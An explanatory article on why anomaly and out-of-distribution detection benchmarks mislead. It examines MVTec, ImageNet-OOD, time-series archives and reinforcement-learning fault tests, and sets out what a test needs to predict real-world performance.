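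*MacrOData* (2026) is a much larger successor, with 790 datasets of semantic anomalies, 856 of statistical outliers and 800 of synthetic data. It keeps the test labels of some datasets private. Having more datasets makes chance differences less of a problem, and detectors can be ranked separately on each of the three groups. In a revised version of their paper, Röchner and colleagues object that *MacrOData*'s descriptions of its datasets, such as "more than 20 features", still don't reflect what real applications need.

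### Photographs of defects

Most research on visual inspection has used MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 products and materials. The dataset has 3,629 defect-free training images and a test set of 467 normal and 1,258 defective images, with 73 types of defect, according to *MIAD* (2022). Nearly three-quarters of the test images are defective, and each product has only 31 normal ones on average. One false alarm among those 31 is a rate of 3%, so the test set is too small to show whether a detector would stop a production line once a day or every few minutes.

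Scores on this set also no longer separate the best detectors. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading models are often less than one percentage point apart in AU-PRO, which averages how much of each defective region a detector marks at low rates of false alarms on normal pixels.

Such scores depend on photographs with plain backgrounds. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD with the same products and defects but random textures as backgrounds. Popular detectors scored between 1.7 and 16 percentage points lower on this version, and their ranking sometimes changed.

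MVTec, the company behind the dataset, has since released two harder ones. MVTec LOCO AD separates structural defects, such as scratches and dents, from logical ones, such as a missing part or a correct part in the wrong place. Researchers can therefore test whether a detector like PatchCore, which compares patches without recording where they belong, fails on logical defects. MVTec AD 2 has more than 8,000 images across eight new scenarios, including transparent and overlapping objects. Its test images include lighting that may not appear in the training images. The labels for part of the test set are secret, and only an evaluation server can provide results for that part.

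On the harder set, detectors again fall well short of a perfect score. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mainstream methods scored below 30% on difficult scenarios such as cans and rice, and that one detector, MSFlow, lost 51.1% of its AU-PRO under mixed lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compared two versions of a detector under one change of lighting. The first version lost less image-level AUROC than the second (1.7 points against 5.1) but more AU-PRO (9.3 points against 4.3). Individual differences of this size may be partly noise, because each combination of product and lighting had only 4 to 12 normal images and the experiment used a single training run.

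### Pictures from unknown classes

Tests of image classifiers usually measure how well they distinguish images in one collection from images in another. OpenOOD, a shared set of protocols first published in 2022, made these tests easier to reproduce by running many methods in the same way. It later added larger datasets and pretrained models, but a shared protocol cannot correct flaws in the images.

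One such flaw is that out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures may contain normal objects. A photograph from a collection of kitchens may show a toaster, which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Suppose 10% of the OOD pictures are normal, and a perfect detector scores them like any other normal picture. Its AUROC will be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and its FPR95 will be 9.5%. A detector could score better only by rejecting normal objects for an irrelevant reason, such as the style of the photograph.

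*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) addresses this flaw with classes hand-picked from ImageNet's larger collection, excluding any that overlap with the normal ones in meaning or appearance. Because both sets come from the same collection, they also differ less in style. On these pictures, many newer algorithms lost their advantage. Many of them turned out to be better at detecting changes in appearance than new kinds of object. Such a detector may still be useful for spotting a dirty lens, but its earlier scores did not show that it could recognise unfamiliar objects.

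### Time series

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular benchmarks, including those from Yahoo and NASA, and found four problems. The first is that many anomalies are trivial to detect. A single line of code solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark by flagging any reading whose jump from the previous one exceeded a limit based on recent jumps. For 193 series, a fixed limit was enough. In about half of the NASA series, the anomaly changes the readings by orders of magnitude.

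Wu and Keogh used each series' labels to search for its settings, so their line of code is not a usable detector. But the search could succeed only because the anomalies stood out as jumps, so finding them with a complex network does not show that the complexity is needed.

The second problem is that some test sets contain too many anomalies. In some NASA series, one continuous anomaly takes up more than half of the test data, and one server in another benchmark has 21 separate anomalies in a short stretch. This density also makes scores hard to interpret. Wu and Keogh describe a weakening pump that fails at midnight ten days in a row. A detector that catches only the first failure can save ten batches, while one that catches only the last can save one, but both get the same score if detections are simply counted.

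The third problem is wrong labels. One Yahoo series contains two almost identical sudden drops, but only one is labelled as an anomaly. Another has a flat stretch labelled as an anomaly in one part but not in the next, so a detector that flags the whole stretch is marked as raising a false alarm on the unlabelled part. The fourth problem is that many recordings stop soon after a machine fails. Anomalies then cluster near the end, and a detector could do well by always predicting an anomaly there.

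To fix these problems, Wu and Keogh released an archive in which each test series should have exactly one anomaly. A detector's score is the share of series in which it locates the anomaly correctly. This design makes results easy to interpret and avoids crowded anomalies. But it doesn't test whether a detector can tell when to raise an alarm, so false alarms need a separate test.

Qinghua Liu and John Paparrizos published the TSB-AD benchmark in 2024. Röchner and colleagues credit it with distinguishing types of anomaly and matching the evaluation to the task, although it still averages over time series that differ in size and complexity.

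### Faults in a simulated spacecraft

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its actions affect what it observes next, so a small fault can change everything that follows. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. They trained the detectors on 30 normal landings, then injected nine types of fault, each in 20 landings. The table shows six of the nine:

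| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in sensor readings | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Engine control stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 |
| Gradual change in how the craft moves | Prediction of the next state | 0.869 |
| Delayed sensor readings | Prediction of the next state | 0.697 |
| Changed movement after one action only | Prediction of the next state | 0.636 |

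Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is normal by itself. The detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 when its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. The detector based on recent statistics had an average AUROC of 0.839 and took 49 steps. The second detector is probably more useful for a spacecraft about to crash.

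Mittag and colleagues also found a fault in the usual way of scoring such tests, which compares readings before and after the fault begins. Many novelty scores drift upwards during a landing even when nothing is wrong. One detector, which measures how fast similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 by this method, but it still had an AUROC of 0.81 on landings with no fault. When Mittag and colleagues instead compared each faulty landing with a normal one at the same moment, its AUROC fell to 0.54.

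*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied the fairer comparison to 15 detectors in six simulated environments. The tests used ten separately trained programs per environment and fault severities chosen without looking at any detector's results. In a pilot with one program and the older scoring method, giving the paper's own detector access to the actions had seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09, but in the full test the gain was 0.01. A simpler version of the detector did about as well by AUROC and raised alarms sooner, so the paper recommends it over the original design.

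### Tuning on the test anomalies

Normal data alone often cannot determine a detector's best settings, so researchers may be tempted to choose the ones that give the best test result. Klüttermann and colleagues point out that choosing a detector, its settings and its threshold without labels is often most of the work in practice. A benchmark result that relies on test labels leaves out that work.

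The resulting bias can be large. A product in MVTec AD has an average of 31 normal and 84 defective test images, which gives an AUROC of 0.80 a standard error of about 0.04. If a researcher tried 20 settings that all had a true AUROC of 0.80, and their errors were independent, the best would appear to reach about 0.88. In practice the bias is smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same images and their errors are therefore correlated. But it can easily exceed the one point that separates the leading models.

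ADBench avoided this problem by using default settings, although a default may suit one algorithm better than another. Keeping labels secret, as MVTec AD 2 and MacrOData do, protects better, but researchers can still do some tuning if they can submit results many times.

### One detector, two verdicts

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when the test data stay the same. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors*, published results for P-15, a NASA series from the Mars Science Laboratory mission. They divided it into 2,797 overlapping windows, of which 80 contained an anomaly. The table compares two versions of their detector with an earlier one, CARLA:

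| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, first version | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Hu and colleagues, second version | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| CARLA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The first version scores well on AUROC but poorly on AUPRC. An AUROC of 0.87 means that, on average, about 13% of the 2,717 normal windows, or 340, score higher than an anomalous window. This is a small share of the normal windows but more than four times the number of anomalous ones, so most alarms would be false at any threshold that catches a typical anomaly.

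CARLA has a much lower AUROC but more than twice the AUPRC. A detector that ranked 32 of the 80 anomalous windows above everything else and placed the other 48 at random among the normal windows would have an AUROC of 0.70 and an AUPRC of about 0.44, close to CARLA's figures. An operator who can check only a few dozen windows would prefer such a detector, but one who must catch nearly every anomalous window and can tolerate many false alarms might prefer the first version.

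The 80 anomalous windows are also less evidence than they appear. Each window covers 60 readings and starts one reading after the last, so a single fault lasting 21 readings produces 21 + 59, or 80, anomalous windows. Two faults far apart would produce at least 120, unless one lay at the very start or end of the series. The comparison on P-15 therefore almost certainly rests on one fault, and another fault on the same spacecraft could produce a different ranking.

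### What a test must contain to predict performance in use

A test can predict a detector's performance only if its normal data resemble what the detector will meet in use, including rare classes, poor lighting and changes that occur after training. The test must also include enough normal inputs. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent normal inputs, we can be 95% confident only that its false alarm rate is below about 3/n. With 31 images, the limit is about 9%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 normal inputs with no false alarms.

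The anomalies should come from separate events, and the engineer should count events instead of windows or pixels. A detector that catches ten out of ten independent faults may miss up to 26% of such faults, at the same level of confidence. Röchner and colleagues add that a random split of a small dataset can leave entire types of anomaly out of the test, so results for each type are more informative than an average. The engineer should also keep at least one type out of the detector's design and tuning, because otherwise the test gives no evidence of how the detector handles types nobody anticipated.

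The engineer should fix the features, settings and threshold before the test, then report the false alarms per day, the share of events caught and the delay before each alarm. If anomalies are more common in the test than in use, the engineer should also recalculate precision for the real base rate.

A factory can collect much of this evidence by running the detector on its production line for a while without acting on the alarms. Inspectors would check every alarm and a random sample of the products that raised none. Without that sample, the factory would learn how many alarms were false but not how many defects the detector had missed.
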